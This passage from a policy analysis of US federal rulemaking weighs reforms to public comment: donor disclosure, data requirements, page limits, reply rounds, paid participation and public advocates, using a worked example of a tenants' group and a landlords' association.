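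Donor privacy is a serious objection to requiring commenters to disclose their funding. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, because the state hadn't tailored it to its needs. A rule that asked only who paid for a particular letter or study would be much narrower, and a local group with no outside money could comply in one sentence. Trade associations already pay for most of their work out of general dues and might respond by paying for all of it that way. The rule would therefore reveal more about who funds campaigns and commissioned studies than about who funds lobbying.

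The most important question about a technical claim is what data it rests on. Agencies have to disclose the critical data behind their own proposals. On the day the House passed H.R. 7528, it debated the Information Quality Assurance Act, which would have required agencies to publish the models, methods and sources they use. That duty falls on the agency, so it doesn't reach a company whose private cost study persuades officials to soften a rule if they don't openly rely on the study.

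Agencies could instead announce that they will give little weight to a figure unless the commenter files the data and method behind it. This is also the best available defence against made-up figures in AI-drafted comments. Companies would object that the data contain trade secrets, but agencies already accept a confidential version along with a redacted public one.

Health researchers raise an objection that is harder to answer, which is that studies of illness often depend on confidential patient records. In January 2021 EPA issued a rule giving less weight to certain health studies whose underlying data were not public. Critics pointed out that the rule would have discounted much of the evidence for strict pollution limits. A federal court threw it out within a month, on procedural grounds. A similar requirement for comments would have to accept a sworn summary or an independent check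 in place of public data, or it would put people who collect evidence from tenants and patients at a disadvantage.

### Helping agencies cope with the volume

The Administrative Conference's nonbinding 2021 recommendation left most decisions to the agencies. It encouraged them to use software that groups duplicates and to consider posting a single example of identical comments. A 2022 article by Balla et al., based on a study the Conference had commissioned, called for both low-tech and high-tech measures.

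Revesz reported in a 2024 statement that one agency had used a government tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, and that dozens of officials shared advice through an informal working group. He also recognised that generative AI can help people who are new to the process. President Biden's 2023 order behind this work required the regulatory office to consider guidance on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

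Reading 30,000 comments would still take about 15 people a full year if staff needed an hour for each, as in the invented dockets. The tool would also help much less with letters that a model had reworded.

The Conference has now returned to the subject with a project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including how they use contractors and AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). Marcum and Paine note that it published a request for public comments in October 2026. The Conference's members are to consider recommendations at a plenary session in December 2027 or June 2028.

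This is probably the most useful official work under way, because it covers the agencies' side of the process, which outsiders can see little of. It is also small and slow. The Conference will pay its consultants a total of at most $25,000, enough to buy about 50,000 fake comments at the rate the broadband industry paid in 2017. By the time the members vote, agencies will have bought and used several more generations of software. The project would do more good if the consultants could get agencies to release accuracy tests of their current tools, which doesn't require a vote.

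A competing proposal in Congress, H.R. 67, would add AI to the tools agencies can use to assess mass comments. Skerry reports that Public Citizen and its allies oppose the bill, mainly because it would expand reviews of existing rules in a way they think favours weakening those rules.

### Page limits and reply rounds

A cap on comment length would address information capture directly. Federal appeals courts limit a main brief to 13,000 words, and lawyers argue complicated cases within that limit. Agencies could likewise limit a comment to, for example, 40 pages, with data in an appendix and a numbered summary of the requested changes at the front. The FCC already expects a summary with longer filings, but no general federal rule limits the length of comments.

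A strict page limit is legally risky because companies need to put every objection on the record before they sue. A court might well side with a company if the limit kept out an important point. An agency could reduce this risk by granting extra pages to anyone who explains why they are needed, as judges do for legal briefs.

Evasion is a bigger problem. A trade association with 30 members can file 30 letters. Dividing up the arguments and persuading members to sign them takes some effort, but not enough to stop a determined group. Requiring a summary only for long letters is harder to evade and easier to defend. Writing one takes a large filer almost no effort with a model's help, and it lets staff and rival groups see what the filer is requesting in a 300-page letter.

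A reply round gives commenters a second, shorter period to answer one another. The FCC routinely holds one, and the Administrative Conference recommended in 2011 that agencies use them where appropriate. Without one, an organisation can file a cost study on the last day, leaving rivals no chance to answer it. A reply round also helps the agency catch figures that may be wrong or invented, because the people best placed to notice an error are often the filer's opponents.

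The usual argument against a reply round is delay, along with the risk that well-resourced actors save their best material for it. An agency can limit replies to a few pages each and to points already in the docket. The more serious problem is that replying takes time, which favours the side with more staff. The FCC's experience does not show that reply rounds narrow the influence gap, since most filers in both rounds of its ordinary dockets are companies and organised groups.

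### Paying people to take part

For decades, California has let groups that take part in proceedings of its Public Utilities Commission, including rulemakings, recover reasonable fees for their lawyers and experts. A group must show that taking part would otherwise be a significant financial hardship and that it made a "substantial contribution", meaning that the commission adopted at least part of what it argued. The utility pays and normally recovers the money from its customers.

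The best-known recipient is The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group that employs its own lawyers and analysts. The commission must make a finding about what a group contributed for every award, so its decisions are an unusually good record of the arguments officials accepted from groups without industry money. In 2013, the state auditor found administrative weaknesses in the scheme but concluded that the commission generally made awards in line with the law.

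This record doesn't prove that the payments caused better decisions, since the commission might have reached some of them anyway. The rule gives groups a reason to make arguments the commission is likely to accept. It also pays them only afterwards, which favors groups that already have lawyers and can wait for the money over newcomers, who can't hire an engineer without knowing whether they will be repaid.

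A federal experiment shows the political danger of paying people to comment. A 1975 law let the Federal Trade Commission pay people to take part in its consumer protection rulemakings if they represented an interest that would otherwise go unheard. The commission could spend up to $1 million a year, and at most a quarter of that could go to businesses the rule would regulate and their representatives. Critics complained that the money went largely to groups that agreed with the commission's staff. Congress became hostile to the commission's ambitious rules in general, and in 1994 it repealed the authority to make the payments.

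An independent body, such as the Conference or a panel of retired judges, could choose the recipients. That would answer much of that criticism, because neither has a proposal of its own to defend. Federal rulemaking has no such general scheme, and the present administration, which is trying to shorten the process, is unlikely to create one.

### Public advocates and official drafting help

Congress has already created an official advocate for one kind of commenter, small businesses. The Office of Advocacy at the Small Business Administration comments on proposed rules on their behalf, and agencies must respond to its comments when they issue a final rule that significantly affects many small firms. EPA, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must also consult small businesses through review panels before proposing such rules, while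 much of the design is still open.

No government-wide office does this for tenants or patients. In the hypothetical heating rule, the existing office could speak for small landlords but not for the people without heat. Jayapal's bill would create an Office of the Public Advocate to help the public take part. Many states have advocates who represent customers in utility cases. Congress authorised an Office of Public Participation at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission in 1978, but it did not open until 2021.

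An advocate has to decide what "the public" wants, which can be hard, as when some disabled travellers disagreed with national organisations about check-in machines. Small firms are easier to represent because they share a fairly clear interest in cheaper compliance. An advocate for a defined group, such as residents of subsidised housing, would be more likely to represent it properly than an advocate for everyone. A government that dislikes the advocate's positions can also cut its budget or appoint someone passive.

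Official help with drafting comments is a cheaper option. Regulations.gov already offers written tips, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes agency chatbots that would add explanation and help with framing. But an agency has little reason to help people find flaws in its own proposal, and it would be hard to detect a chatbot that steered them towards harmless requests for clarification. Another body could run the service and publish the chatbot's instructions. No general federal service of this kind exists.

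### What the tenants' group would gain

The worked example allows a rough comparison of these ideas. The comparison starts from the case where models help with both drafting and interpreting, so the tenants have 44 hours for points that take 13 hours each. The effects on hours in the table are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

| Proposal | Assumed effect | Tenants' points | Association's points |
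|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 3 | 26 |
| Proof of identity | 2 hours per letter | 3 | 26 |
| Disclosure of funders | Half an hour per letter | 3 | 26 |
| Data and method for every point | 2 more hours per point | 2 | 22 |
| Official drafting help for newcomers | Saves the last hour of drafting per point | 3 | 26 |
| Ready-made forms and advice for collecting evidence | Saves newcomers 4 hours per point | 4 | 26 |
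| Paid expert for the tenants | Saves 8 hours per point, after 8 hours to apply | 7 | 26 |
| 40-page limit | At most 10 points per letter | 3 | 10 |

Only the proposals that make evidence easier to gather let the tenants make more points, because models have already made drafting easy and more help with it adds nothing. An agency could make some evidence easier to gather for very little money, for example by publishing a one-page form on which tenants record the date, the indoor temperature and the landlord's response. The form would also make two hundred tenants' records comparable, which staff would value more than two hundred letters.

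Requiring data for every point removes a third of the tenants' points and about 15% of the association's. The agency could instead require data only for commissioned studies and cost estimates, and accept the tenants' logs as they are. Identity checks have little effect in the table only because one person files the letter. If all the tenants whose logs support the letter had to prove their identity, some would withdraw, and the group would lose evidence it had spent most of its time collecting.

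The page limit would let the agency's staff read all the points the tenants already make, though it wouldn't give the tenants new ones. The two letters would total 52 pages, and staff can study 80, so they would read both letters in full regardless of order. If the association got three of its members to file letters too, it could make all 26 of its points again, and staff could no longer be sure of reaching the tenants' points without the summaries.

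A reply round would force the tenants to choose between making a third point of their own and answering the association. If they made only two points, they would have 18 hours left. Reading the association's letter with a model's help might take six hours, and each two-page answer four, so they could answer three of the association's points. This could be worthwhile if the association's cost estimate contained a mistake that the tenants knew about from their own buildings, but not if they spent their last 12 hours answering weak objections that the agency was going to reject anyway.

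A panel like the one small businesses get would take perhaps four hours and let the tenants keep their three points. They could also tell the agency about the broken boilers before it settled on ten days.
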